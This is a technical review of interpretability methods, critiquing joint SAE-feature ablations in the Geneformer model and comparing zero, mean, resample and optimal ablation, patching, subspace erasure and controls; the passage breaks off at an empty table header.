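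For the joint ablations, he built eight triplets, each with one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven, all three features belong to the same pathway or closely related ones. The eighth mixes the response to DNA damage with mitosis, the process in which a cell divides its chromosomes. He ran 200 K562 cells through the intact model, then repeated the run with each feature, each pair, and all three features ablated. After each run, he recorded the SAE features at layer 17.

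The effect of an ablation on a later feature is *d*, an average change divided by a standard deviation. The ratio for a triplet is

*R* = |*d*_ABC| / (|*d*_A| + |*d*_B| + |*d*_C|)

and the ratio for a pair is the same with two features.

| Triplet | Mean pair ratio | Triplet ratio | Superadditive targets | Added by third feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesicle transport | 0.73 | 0.607 | 0 | 0.072 |
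| Vesicle transport | 0.72 | 0.593 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Vesicle transport | 0.74 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Mitosis | 0.78 | 0.585 | 0 | 0.184 |
| Mitosis | 0.78 | 0.594 | 0 | 0.162 |
| Metabolism | 0.73 | 0.548 | 2 | 0.006 |
| Metabolism | 0.77 | 0.669 | 1 | 0.012 |
| DNA damage and mitosis | 0.74 | 0.556 | 4 | 0.172 |

The seven same-pathway triplets have a mean ratio of 0.60. (The paper gives 0.594 as the mean, but that is the median.) A target is one later feature for one triplet. Of 5,000 targets that at least one ablation significantly affected, 4,703 (94.1 percent) were subadditive, 290 were additive, and 7 (0.14 percent) were superadditive.

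Kendiukhov compares the triplets with an earlier result for 20 pairs of same-pathway features, which had a median ratio of 0.74 and no superadditive effects. He attributes this result to his circuit-tracing study, but according to its preprint, that study ablated only single features and left pairs unexplored. The main text of the published version doesn't describe a pair experiment either. This discrepancy matters little because the eight triplets contain 24 pairs of their own, and the mean pair ratio in each triplet is between 0.72 and 0.78.

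### The argument for redundancy

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer is massively redundant. He argues that many features carry copies of the same information about a pathway, so removing two of them removes most of that information. As evidence, he cites the last column of the table, which shows that the third feature usually contributed little once the other two were gone. He also cites pruning research, in which researchers delete a large part of a network's weights without harming its performance.

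The pruning comparison is weak. Pruning is harmless when the network doesn't need the deleted parts, whereas ablating single features in Geneformer has clear effects. Interchangeable copies would also give a superadditive result, as in the OR gate. The circuit-tracing study draws the opposite conclusion about the same model. In that study, Kendiukhov found that 80.1 percent of the significant effects of single ablations were reductions in a later feature, and argued that features mostly encode information that later features need, not redundant information.

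If the later feature gets its information from the earlier one, the two lie on a shared path. "Redundancy" could still describe a subadditive result in that case, because both features carry the same information, but the word leaves out the shared path, which is the more informative explanation.

The claim that redundancy deepens with the number of features also needs care. If each single effect is 1 and effects combine as they do for a target score, a pair ratio of 0.75 means a joint effect of 1.5 and an interaction of −0.5. Without a three-way interaction, three such pairs would lower the triplet's effect from 3 to 1.5, a ratio of 0.5. The observed ratio of 0.60 corresponds to an effect of 1.8, so the three-way interaction would be about +0.3. The triplets thus fall less far below the sum of the single effects than their pairs would suggest. Kendiukhov defines this three-way term in his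 methods but reports only the ratios.

### Could the features lie on one path?

The three features of each triplet come from different layers, so every pair has an upstream and a downstream feature, and the two may share a path. Kendiukhov's paper doesn't report whether ablating the upstream feature changed the downstream one.

His circuit-tracing study suggests how likely this is. According to the preprint, ablating one layer 0 feature significantly changed roughly 200 of the 4,608 features in each of the next five layers, or between 4 and 5 percent. The published version adds that the changed features shared a database label with the ablated one 6.2 times as often as expected by chance. If both figures applied to the triplets, a layer 0 feature would significantly affect a layer 5 feature with the same label a little over a quarter of the time. Shared paths therefore likely explain some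 of the pairs, but probably not all.

Some individual examples look very much like paths. The preprint describes a layer 0 feature for DNA damage whose ablation strongly reduces a layer 5 feature for DNA damage (*d* = −3.84). Ablating the layer 5 feature reduces a layer 17 feature for the transition into mitosis (−2.66). Ablating the layer 0 feature also reduces the layer 17 feature (−2.30), and Kendiukhov calls this a "skip connection" that bypasses layer 5. The evidence doesn't establish a bypass, because the −2.30 is a total effect. It includes whatever reaches layer 17 through the layer 5 feature, which could be all of it. If ablating both features reduced the layer 17 feature's average activation no further than ablating the layer 5 feature alone, there would be no sign of a bypass.

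The third feature's small contribution has a similar explanation. Kendiukhov doesn't state which layer the third feature in each triplet came from. If it was layer 11, ablating the two earlier features may have already made the third inactive, in which case ablating it too would do nothing. His method can encode the activations at every later layer after an ablation, so he would only need to look up the third feature's activation in the run where the other two are ablated.

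It is also unclear whether the joint ablations recomputed the later features' SAE coefficients. When tracing single features, Kendiukhov saved time by storing each cell's intact coefficients in advance. If the joint ablations subtracted these stored values, the measured joint effect would normally be too large, and the true overlap would be larger than reported. This couldn't explain why the joint effects fall below the sum of the separate effects.

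The average ratios for the eight triplets all lie between 0.72 and 0.78. A shared path would not easily explain this uniformity, because if only some pairs were connected, we would expect some ratios near 1 and others well below it. Averaging over three pairs and many targets hides some of the variation, but such similar averages suggest a cause that affects every triplet in the same way.

### What the effect size measures

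One such cause may be the effect size measure, *d*. In the published circuit-tracing study, *d* is the mean change in a later feature divided by the standard deviation of that change across cells, so it measures how consistent the change is rather than how large. If an ablation's effect doubled in every cell, the mean and the standard deviation would both double and *d* would stay the same.

Suppose that ablating feature A lowers the activation of a later feature by 1 in half of the cells and by 3 in the other half. The mean change is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so *d* is 2, ignoring the sign. Feature B has the same distribution of effects, and the two effects add exactly in every cell. The joint *d* now depends on which cells B affects most:

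| Where B has its larger effect | Joint change | Mean | Standard deviation | *d* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same cells as A | 2 or 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| In cells unrelated to A's | 2, 4 or 6 | 4 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 0.71 |

Neither case involves an interaction, yet both ratios are well below 1. If B had its larger effect in exactly the other half of the cells, the joint change would be 4 in every cell, so the standard deviation would be zero and the ratio would have no upper limit.

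For *n* effects of equal size that vary independently between cells, the ratio is 1/√*n*. This is 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triplets. We can compare these values with Kendiukhov's and with those of a perfect chain in which each feature passes on everything it receives:

| Case | Pair ratio | Triplet ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Additive effects, measured by the mean change | 1 | 1 |
| Additive effects, unrelated between cells, measured by *d* | 0.71 | 0.58 |
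| Additive effects, largest in the same cells, measured by *d* | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Perfect chain | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Geneformer, same pathway | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Geneformer, DNA damage and mitosis | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Geneformer's ratios are very close to those of features that don't interact. A lack of interaction would also explain why superadditive targets are scarce. When three equal effects add exactly, the ratio exceeds 1 only if the average correlation between them is below −1/3, so each feature would have to matter most in the cells where the others matter least.

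This explanation depends on whether the triplet experiment used the same *d*. The triplet paper refers to Cohen's *d* between the intact and ablated activations but doesn't repeat the formula. Cohen's *d* often divides by the standard deviation of the activations themselves. That standard deviation would change much less from run to run, so additive effects would give a ratio near 1. Kendiukhov has published his code, so somebody could check the formula without running the model again. Until then, the ratios are poor evidence for either redundancy or shared paths.

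This explanation doesn't quite account for how little the third feature adds. If the three effects were equal and independent, the third feature would add about 0.32 times its own *d* to the joint effect. The significant effects in the circuit-tracing study have an average size of 1.05, so we might expect it to add around 0.3. The medians in the table are all lower, and four of the eight are below 0.05. The third feature may have had little effect on most targets even on its own, since a target counts if any of the ablations affects it. It may also have been inactive once the first two were ablated, as we would expect if the three shared a path.

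The measure also limits what can be concluded from the absence of superadditive effects. A pure OR gate would still be visible, because only the joint ablation would have an effect, but a partial backup might not be. If removing both features had twice the effect of the two single ablations added together in every cell, *d* would be the same as in the additive case. The results are therefore evidence against features that replace each other completely, but much weaker evidence against features that do so partly.

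*Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier study by Kendiukhov, reports a related problem, a large bias from non-additivity when researchers rank the components of Geneformer and a similar model, scGPT, by inserting activations from one run into another. According to the post, this bias undermines the rankings and probably affects language models too.

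### Later features that are already off

A floor at zero could also lower the joint effects. Kendiukhov's SAEs keep only the 32 largest coefficients at each position and set the rest to zero. An ablation that weakens a later feature only moderately can therefore reduce it to zero, because another feature takes its place among the 32. This might happen often, since four fifths of the significant effects in the circuit-tracing study are reductions. Looking only at later features that stay active in all the runs would give some idea of how much this matters, although it would favour features that the ablations affect less.

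The other fifth of the effects are increases, so some effects may partly cancel, which looks subadditive in an unsigned ratio. If the signs were independent, this would happen for about a third of the targets, but the effects of features from the same pathway probably agree in sign more often than they would by chance.

A class score would avoid the first problem and could avoid the second. Geneformer was trained to predict hidden genes, so it outputs a logit for every gene. The logit of one hidden gene could serve as the target score. Using it might give quite different results, because changes in late features don't always reach the output. Kendiukhov mentions that he had earlier found that removing whole attention heads and MLPs from these models had no measurable effect on their behaviour.

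### The single cross-pathway triplet

If features from one pathway carry the same information, features from different pathways should overlap less, and their ratio should be closer to 1. But the only cross-pathway triplet has a ratio of 0.556, the second lowest of the eight. It has four of the seven superadditive targets, but four is very few when triplets average hundreds of targets each.

The triplet isn't a good control in any case, because the two pathways are closely linked. Cells with damaged DNA stop dividing until they have repaired it, and in the models, the preprint reports 300 effects of DNA damage features on later features for the cell cycle. A proper control would use triplets of unrelated features, matched for layer and for the size of their single effects. If those also had ratios near 0.75 and 0.60, the subadditivity would have nothing to do with pathways.

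Such a control would also have to include features that are harder to label. Kendiukhov could choose his triplets only from features with a known pathway, which excludes 46 percent of the active features at layer 5. This choice can affect the results. In his circuit-tracing study, 52.4 percent of the effects connected features that shared a label when the source features were well labelled, compared with 21.5 to 26.3 percent when they were randomly sampled.

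The triplet experiment is smaller than it looks, because its 5,000 targets all come from eight sets of ablations in one model and one cell line. Later features that respond to the same ablation are not independent observations. When Kendiukhov traced single features in three types of immune cell, any two types shared only 18 to 26 percent of their combined significant effects, though the shared effects were similar in size. Which later features respond therefore depends heavily on the cell type, and the joint effects may depend on it just as much.

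## How the way of ablating changes the result

Kendiukhov's paper does not specify whether his joint ablations subtracted coefficients stored from the intact run. That choice alone can completely hide a shared path. The replacement value, the reference images and the quality of the SAE can also change the size of an overlap, and sometimes its sign.

### Clamping and subtracting

In the chain with *u* = 3, *d* = *u* + 2 and *y* = *d*, the overlap is 3 if the joint run clamps *d* to zero, but 0 if it subtracts *d*'s intact contribution instead.

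The drops also add up whenever the score is some function of *u* plus a constant times *d*. The upstream ablation lowers the score by Δ_U, and subtracting a fixed amount from *d* then lowers it by exactly Δ_D more, however much of the upstream effect passes through the downstream node.

Another procedure freezes every activation at its intact value and removes only what each node adds directly to the score. The three procedures give different results for the same chain:

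| Procedure | Δ_U | Δ_D | Δ_UD | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the network, then clamp *d* | 3 | 5 | 5 | Does the upstream effect survive when *d* can't change? |
| Recompute the network, then subtract *d*'s intact contribution | 3 | 5 | 8 | Does the score respond nonlinearly to the two removals? |
| Freeze all activations, then subtract direct contributions | 0 | 5 | 5 | How much does each node add directly? |

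Only clamping tests for a shared path.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, measured the error of frozen estimates in small transformers that looked up a value from a list. The ablations removed a few directions from the output of attention heads and MLPs. When only one component was ablated and everything after it was recomputed, the estimate matched a network with edited weights to within 0.00001 logits. For joint ablations, the estimate held the surviving outputs at their intact values, and the largest error exceeded 10 logits for some sets of components. For comparison, the median size of the score after single ablations was between 3.9 and 8.5 logits.

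Across 39 sets of components, larger errors were associated with worse predictions of the edited network's answers (rank correlation −0.83). Khemais had hoped to find an error size below which the estimate was safe, but the proposed cutoff failed on new sets. A researcher who checks the code only on single ablations would miss the problem, because it arises only when components are ablated together.

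### What each replacement value removes

Clamping requires choosing a value, such as zero or the mean. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set and its variation around that average. Mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation also removes the average.

We can use the same split to compare how far each method moves an activation. Let *m* be the activation's mean over the reference inputs and *V* its variance. The average squared distance between the original and the replacement is then:

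| Method | Replacement | What it keeps | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing | *V* + *m*² |
| Mean | The mean, *m* | The mean | *V* |
| Resample | The value on another, random input | The mean and the normal spread | 2*V* |
| Optimal | The constant *a* that does the least damage | Whatever *a* conveys | *V* + (*a* − *m*)² |

Mean ablation moves the activation least on average, but it can still produce a value that the network never normally computes. For example, a feature that is always either 0 or 10 might have a mean of 5. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this kind of objection but uses mean ablation anyway, partly because it gave much more complete circuits than patching.

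Resample ablation inserts a value that the network does compute, but it moves the activation √2 times as far as mean ablation, because both the original and the replacement vary. It would therefore be expected to do more damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that, in an image model, resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of twelve blocks and significantly less in none. However, the average difference was only 0.18 percentage points, and the blocks ranked almost identically under the two methods.

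Zero and mean ablation should give similar results when *m* is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated units in seven language models both ways. In five models, average activations were close to zero, and the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

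The choice between zero and mean ablation can change whether an upstream component appears to drive a downstream feature. In an informal experiment on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, setting the output of attention head 3 to zero reduced an SAE feature for repeated text by 57 percent, but replacing it with its mean raised the feature by 7 percent. Head 2 had the largest effect under mean ablation, raising the feature by 14 percent, but almost no effect under zero ablation. No head looked like the feature's main source under mean ablation.

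For an SAE feature, the two methods usually differ less. If a feature's coefficient is 5 on 2 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.1, so replacing the coefficient with its mean is almost the same as setting it to zero. The methods can differ much more if the reference set contains only one class. Over photographs of cars, a wheel feature's mean might be 4.8, and mean ablation would leave nearly all of it in place. The feature would then seem irrelevant to "car" because every reference image had wheels. The reference set must include other classes if the test is meant to show why the network scores "car" above them.

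### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a network. Deletion removes information about the input that the network needs, while spoofing inserts information that is wrong or conflicts with the other activations. If a researcher replaces a wheel feature's value on a photograph of a car with its value on a photograph of a boat, later layers receive evidence of windows and headlights but not wheels, a combination that may never have occurred in training.

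Optimal ablation replaces the ablated value with the constant that changes the network's predictions least, averaged over the task's inputs. No other replacement that ignores the input can change them less on average. The expected change from a random replacement is an average of the changes from many constants, so it can't be below the change from the best one.

Li and Janson measured how much the loss increased when they ablated each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the name task. For the median component, the increase under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the increase under zero ablation, 17.7 percent of that under resampling and 33.0 percent of that under mean ablation. Most of the increase under the other three methods must come from spoofing, which is damage from the replacement itself, because the optimal constant conveys no more about the particular input than their replacements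 do.

Optimal ablation is harder to use in the three-ablation experiment because the best constant depends on what else the researcher ablates. The best *d*₀ in the downstream-only run may not be the best in the joint run, but the derivation of the overlap needs the same *d*₀ in both. Using the same constant may bring some spoofing back into the joint run, but it is still better than using different ones, because the researcher can check how much the result changes with other constants. The search for the constant should also use images from several classes. If every image shows a car, the best constant for the car feature is probably one that means "car".

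### When the overlap changes with the replacement

In a perfect chain, the overlap is all of Δ_U whatever the replacement value. In other networks, the overlap as a fraction of Δ_U can change with the replacement value. Take the earlier network with *u* = 1, *d* = *u* + 1 and *y* = *u* + *d* + *u* × *d*. With zero ablation, the overlap was three quarters of Δ_U. If the means are 0.5 for *u* and 1.5 for *d*, mean ablation gives drops of 2.25 for *u*, 1 for *d* and 2.25 for both, so the overlap is 1, or 44 percent of Δ_U. The fraction is smaller in the same network because the product term matters less when the nodes move less.

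The sign of the interaction can change too. Suppose two independent nodes support a class whose logit is 3 in a two-class network, and the researcher measures the class's probability. If each ablation lowers the logit by 1.5, the additivity ratio is 1.68. If a harsher replacement lowers it by 6 each time, the ratio is 0.53. Nonlinear functions inside the network can cause the same reversal when the researcher measures a logit.

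It therefore makes sense to run the experiment with at least two replacement values. For SAE features, zero is a reasonable main choice, and the mean over a mixed set of classes can serve as a check. If the overlap fraction changes a lot between the two, the nodes probably interact, and a single percentage for "the shared path" would be misleading.

### How sensitive circuit measurements are

In 2024, Miller and colleagues tested how much the ablation method affects a related measurement. Researchers often ablate everything outside a circuit and report how much of the intact model's logit difference remains. For the name-task circuit in GPT-2, the original study had reported 87 percent. Miller and colleagues got lower figures when they used resampling instead of mean ablation, or when they ablated at every position in the text. They got substantially higher figures when they ablated edges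 instead of nodes. When they ablated edges only at the positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100 percent, although this version matches the original hypothesis best.

Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave higher figures than averaging the logit differences first. A few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands because their intact logit difference was close to zero. The overlap fraction is unstable for the same reason when Δ_U is small.

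There may be no single correct way to ablate, as a compiled transformer shows. The transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only information about position. That connection counts as necessary under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling from another input, which leaves it unchanged because positions are the same in every input. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. A feature in an image classifier that is equally active for every class would present the same problem.

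More recent studies often measure this sensitivity directly. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps its sets of attention heads fixed and compares removal with patching in two directions, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reran its search for backup heads with zero, the mean, a resampled value, and random noise with the same mean and spread as replacements. Across these four replacements, the AUC ranged from 0.603 to 0.753 for single ablations and from 0.941 to 0.974 for conditional co-ablation. Comparing a head's effect in two states gave a more stable ranking than measuring it in one. This is encouraging for the three-ablation experiment, which makes a similar comparison, but the size of an interaction could still vary with the replacement even if the ranking does not.

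### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Activation patching copies a node's value from one run, the donor, into another, the receiver. Patching the car feature into a photograph of a boat can produce the answer "car" even when ablating that feature in a photograph of a car doesn't remove the answer. This can happen in a linear network too.

Khemais shows that the way of ablating changes the result for nodes that add their contributions to a score whose sign decides the answer. Patching a node from a donor run into a receiver run changes the receiver's score by the node's contribution in the donor minus its contribution in the receiver. Zero ablation only removes the node's contribution in the receiver. Suppose the receiver's score is −1, and each of several nodes contributes −0.5 there and +1 in the donor. Patching any one node raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, and reverses the answer.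 Zero-ablating any one node raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. This happens without any backup, because nothing else in the network responds to the ablation.

In one of the trained networks, patching the output of the first MLP reversed the answer in 85 percent of cases, and the median change in score was slightly larger than needed to match the donor's score. But ablating the weights that feed the same site still left 57 percent of answers correct.

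*Beyond Importance* (2026) compares the effect of swapping a component's content with the effect of deleting the component, to tell whether the component carries content that the task needs. For the two groups of components it examined most closely in GPT-2 small, zero and mean ablation led to the same classification, but the size of the difference between the effects of swapping and deleting depended on the type of ablation.

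Resample ablation patches a feature's value from another image (the donor) into the intact run, so the drop in score depends on what the donor contains. If the donor is another car, ablating the wheel feature may not change the score. In the joint run, taking the upstream value from a boat and the downstream value from a dog could disrupt the network in a way that neither single ablation does. Each image should therefore have one donor, which supplies both features' values in all the runs.

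### When the information survives

A clamped feature can't change, but other directions in the same layer may carry the same information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested for this with probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a variable from a layer's activations. The networks had to track a quantity, such as whether the number of ones so far was odd, as they read a sequence.

Jiang trained a probe, removed the direction it used, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was about as accurate as the first. In a transformer that tracked the depth of nested brackets, accuracy was 1.000 before and after. In 58 of 60 trained networks, removing one direction changed the probe's accuracy by at most 0.02.

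The simplest explanation is that the layer stores the value more than once. If it stores *y* as the pair (*y*, *y*), removing the first number leaves the second, which a new probe can read instead. Later layers may or may not read the second copy too. A large drop in the score would show that they relied on the removed copy, and no drop would show that they didn't, but neither result would show whether the network needs the information.

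In the three-ablation experiment, an unablated copy of the downstream feature looks like a path that bypasses it. Suppose *u* = 3, a later layer holds two copies of *u*, and the score is their sum. Ablating *u* lowers the score by 6, ablating one copy lowers it by 3, and ablating both *u* and that copy lowers it by 6. Only half of Δ_U overlaps with the effect of ablating the copy. The other half avoids the ablated copy but passes through the same information in the same layer. If *u* were a wheel feature and the ablated copy were an SAE's car feature, half of the wheel feature's effect would bypass that one SAE feature, but it would not bypass the network's representation of cars.

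To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang removes one probe direction after another until no linear probe does better than guessing, or until a limit is reached. Deleting all these directions from the running network is called subspace erasure. It tests whether the network can do the task without any of the directions a linear probe could use to read the variable, whereas deleting a single direction tests only whether the network needs that one.

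On two of the tasks, removing a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 percent. Erasing a subspace had a much larger effect, removing 78 to 98 percent of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Erasing random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of at most 3.9 percent, so the larger effect was not just due to deleting many directions.

Many erasures reached the limit of 100 directions, in layers with only 128 dimensions, while a probe could still predict the variable better than chance. On the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions removed 31 to 64 percent of the accuracy above chance, so Jiang compared the results at 32 directions instead. The method would also miss the variable if a network stored it in a form that no linear probe can decode.

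In the three-ablation experiment, erasing too large a subspace can also exaggerate how much of the upstream node's effect passes through the downstream one, because it would remove the upstream node's direct contribution to the score, which the transformer's running total also carries. Erasing the whole layer would block every effect from earlier layers, so any upstream node would appear to act entirely through the downstream one. A researcher should therefore plot the overlap against the number of erased directions and compare it with the overlap for random subspaces of the same size. If the overlap grows quickly with a few car-related directions but stays flat with random ones, copies of the car feature are a plausible explanation.

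### Faults of SAE features

Subtracting an SAE feature's term from the activation can also leave part of the feature in place. The SAE computes the feature's coefficient from the activation's dot product with a reading direction *w*, which can differ from the direction *v* used to rebuild the activation. Subtracting the coefficient times *v* lowers that dot product by the coefficient times *w* · *v*. If *w* · *v* is 0.8, encoding the edited activation again gives a fifth of the original coefficient.

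If later layers read the feature in the same way as the SAE, the downstream ablation in the chain would leave 1 of the original 5, and the joint ablation would leave 0.4 of the 2 that remain after the upstream ablation. The drops would be 3 for the upstream ablation, 4 for the downstream ablation and 4.6 for both together. The overlap would then be 2.4, or 80 percent of Δ_U, so a fifth of the upstream effect would appear to bypass the downstream feature even though the chain is perfect. An easy way to check for this is to encode the edited activation again.

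The reconstruction error can also look like a bypass if the researcher keeps it in the activation, because it may contain part of what the car feature was supposed to capture. In the SAEs that Li trained, it accounted for 4.5 to 10.5 percent of the layer's variance. Any influence of the wheel feature that passes through the later layer's error survives the ablation of the car feature and counts as bypass. The researcher must also recompute this error in the joint run, as in the upstream-only run, because restoring the error from the intact run would put back information that the upstream ablation removed.

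An SAE may also split one concept across several features, such as one for the fronts of cars and another for their sides. Ablating one leaves the other in place, as with the two copies above. To look for such features, the researcher can check which ones are active on the same images and have similar effects on the score, then ablate them as a group.

However, splitting is not the main reason features differ between training runs. In Li's test of whether ablations carry over between random seeds, using several features of the second SAE instead of one hardly helped. In the setting with the most passes, a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features reproduced 1,852 of 2,560 ablations (72 percent), compared with 1,790 (70 percent) for single matches. None of 4,608 randomly reassigned pairs passed, so the matches were far better than chance.

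Repeating the three-ablation experiment with new SAEs requires both of its features to carry over. In Li's results for two layers of the image model DINOv2, with SAEs of the same size, about 12 percent of matched pairs passed at layer 6 and 41 percent at layer 11. If passing at one layer were independent of passing at the other, both features would carry over in only about 5 percent of cases. The overlap might still be similar when the features differ somewhat, but we would have to repeat the experiment to know.

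Li also offers a cheap way to find features worth repeating it with. It compares what the two features add to the edited layer:

layer error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

Here *c* is the cosine between the features' directions, *ρ* is the cosine between their coefficients over all image positions, and *r* is the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. Two features with *c* = 0.96, *ρ* = 0.9 and *r* = 1 have an error of 0.27, just above the limit of 0.25, so they count as different even though their directions are almost the same. This rule wrongly predicted the result of the full test for only 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting.

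### Matched controls

Removing almost any part of a network does some damage. In the study of syntactic agreement, mean-ablating the selected units lowered performance by 7.88 percent on average, and mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.82 percent. Without the random units for comparison, most of the damage would have looked specific to grammar. The study replaced each ablated unit's activation with a single average over all units, which may be a poor substitute for the unit's own mean.

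Random control nodes should come from the same layer as the node being tested, and ablating them should change the activation by about as much. An SAE feature drawn at random is often inactive on the image, so removing it does nothing and makes any real feature look important by comparison. Jiang therefore also removed random directions whose variance was within 20 percent of the probe direction's. Removing them eliminated at most 0.4 percent of the accuracy above chance, so the amount of variance removed does not explain the large drops.

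Matching the single ablations is not enough, because the claim is about the interaction. The joint run needs controls of its own:

| Upstream node | Downstream node | If the overlap is as large as for the real pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with a similar Δ_U | Real | The downstream ablation weakens earlier effects in general |
| Real | Random, with a similar Δ_D | Any later damage of this size weakens the upstream effect |
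| Random, with a similar Δ_U | Random, with a similar Δ_D | A floor or a curve in the score may explain the overlap |

These controls match the real pair's drops as well as its activations, because a floor or a curve affects large drops more than small ones. Matching random nodes may be hard to find if few features have drops as large as the real pair's. Combining several weaker features into one random node would help, though it makes the control less exact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Comparing the real pair with a similar number of random pairs would show whether its overlap is unusual.

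Researchers should choose the features on one set of images and run the experiment on another. This matters most with resample ablation when each run draws its own replacements. Selection then favors features that happened to get damaging replacements in the single runs. The joint run draws new ones, so its drop tends to be smaller than the sum of the single drops. Li trained the SAEs on 4,000 images, used 500 others to predict which pairs would match, scored the pairs on another 500, and repeated the scoring on 500 fresh ones. The number of passing pairs hardly changed, for example from 1,790 to 1,783.

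If new images aren't available, the random comparison has to repeat the selection step too. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does this by swapping labels within pairs of inputs and rerunning the whole selection procedure each time. A result counts as unusual only if it exceeds what the same procedure produces when the labels carry no information.

### A confidence interval for the interaction

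All four runs use the same images, so the interaction can be calculated for each image before averaging. Some images have large drops in every run and others have small drops, and much of this variation cancels in the subtraction.

Suppose each of the three drops has a standard deviation of 2 over 100 images, and the interaction has one of 0.5. The standard error of the mean interaction is then 0.05. A researcher who treated the three drops as independent measurements would get 0.35 instead. A mean interaction of −0.3 would be six standard errors from zero in the first calculation and less than one in the second.

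A bootstrap is a more convenient way to get an interval for the overlap as a fraction of Δ_U. The researcher draws a new sample of images with replacement, averages the overlap and Δ_U over that sample, and divides the average overlap by the average Δ_U. Repeating this 2,000 times and discarding the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the results gives a 95 percent interval. If the intervals for Δ_U include values near zero, the fraction is too unstable to report.

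An interval covers variation only in what the researcher resamples. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), which ablates single SAE features while keeping the error, states the resampling unit for each of its intervals. Li resamples features and keeps the SAEs fixed, so those intervals cover other features from the same SAEs but not newly trained SAEs. Resampling images shows whether the overlap of one pair would hold for similar images, but gives no information about other pairs. Crops of one photograph aren't independent, so they should be resampled together.

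The interaction for each image is also worth plotting. An average near zero could mean either that the two features act independently on every image, or that they share a path on half of the images and replace each other on the rest.

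## Further tests before calling the nodes a circuit

The four runs can't distinguish a shared path from an AND gate, however many images a researcher uses. Of the few extra measurements that would, the easiest is the downstream features' activation in the upstream-only run, which the network already computes.

### Does the downstream activation change?

If the downstream node has the same value in the upstream-only run (*d*′) as in the intact run (*d*₁) on every image, none of the upstream effect passes through that activation. The pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction are then both zero, because each compares scores at *d*₁ with scores at *d*′. Any overlap must therefore be reference interaction.

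Ablating one node and measuring the other distinguishes two networks that gave identical scores earlier. In the chain with *u* = 1 and *d* = *u*, ablating *u* lowers *d* from 1 to 0. In the network that multiplies two unconnected nodes, *a* and *b*, ablating *a* leaves *b* at 1.

Researchers should compare the activations image by image, because a feature whose activation falls by 2 on half of the images and rises by 2 on the rest has an average change of zero. They should also use images on which the downstream feature is active, since ablation can't lower the activation of a feature that is already inactive. Even then, an unchanged activation only rules out a path through that feature, and the upstream feature could still act through another car feature in the same layer.

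For an attention head or a group of features, the size of the activation may matter less than the information it carries. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a small transformer that applies made-up functions defined by examples in the prompt. One head passes on the position of a symbol in the question, and a later head's outputs cluster by that position. Ablating the earlier head together with another that does a similar job made these clusters disappear, so the later head depends on the earlier ones for this information.

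Even if ablating the upstream node changes the downstream activation, the upstream node may not affect the score through the downstream one. Suppose the upstream activation is *u* = 1, the downstream activation is *d* = *u* + 1 and the score is *y* = *u* × min(*d*, 1). Setting *u*, *d* or both to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, and setting *u* to 0 also lowers *d* from 2 to 1. But min(*d*, 1) is still 1 when *d* falls to 1, so none of the upstream node's effect on the score passes through *d*.

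### Restoring the downstream node

To test whether the change matters, the researcher ablates the upstream node, sets the downstream node back to *d*₁, and runs the rest of the network. The share of the upstream drop that this recovers is

share recovered = [*y*(*u*₀, *d*₁) − *y*(*u*₀, *d*′)] / Δ_U

The numerator is the pure indirect effect. In the perfect chain, ablating the upstream node lowers the score from 5 to 2, and restoring the downstream node brings it back to 5, so the share is 1. In the chain with a bypass, ablation lowers the score from 8 to 2 and restoration raises it to 5, so the share is 0.5. In the last example, restoring *d* recovers nothing.

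With SAE features, the researcher should restore only the chosen coefficient and leave the other features and the reconstruction error as the network recomputed them. Restoring the whole layer would recover the entire score regardless of what the chosen feature does, because every route to the output passes through that layer.

In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) ran this test on groups of SAE features. They gave seven Gemma and Llama models (2 to 12 billion parameters) short texts in which people describe an experience, and compared the logits for six emotions. The combined dataset had 9,870 texts.

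They looked for features that were strongly active at the last token of texts about a given emotion, ablated each one separately, and kept those whose effect was concentrated on particular emotions. They then reduced each group to the smallest number of features at which the joint effect levelled off, leaving an average of 3.3 features per layer for each emotion.

They then used the group for one emotion in one layer as the upstream node and the same emotion's group in the next layer that contained one as the downstream node. They compared four conditions: no ablation, ablating the upstream group, ablating the downstream group, and ablating the upstream group while restoring the downstream one. The table gives the averages over the seven models and the range of the recovered share across them.

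| Emotion | Upstream drop | Downstream drop | Logit restored | Share recovered | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
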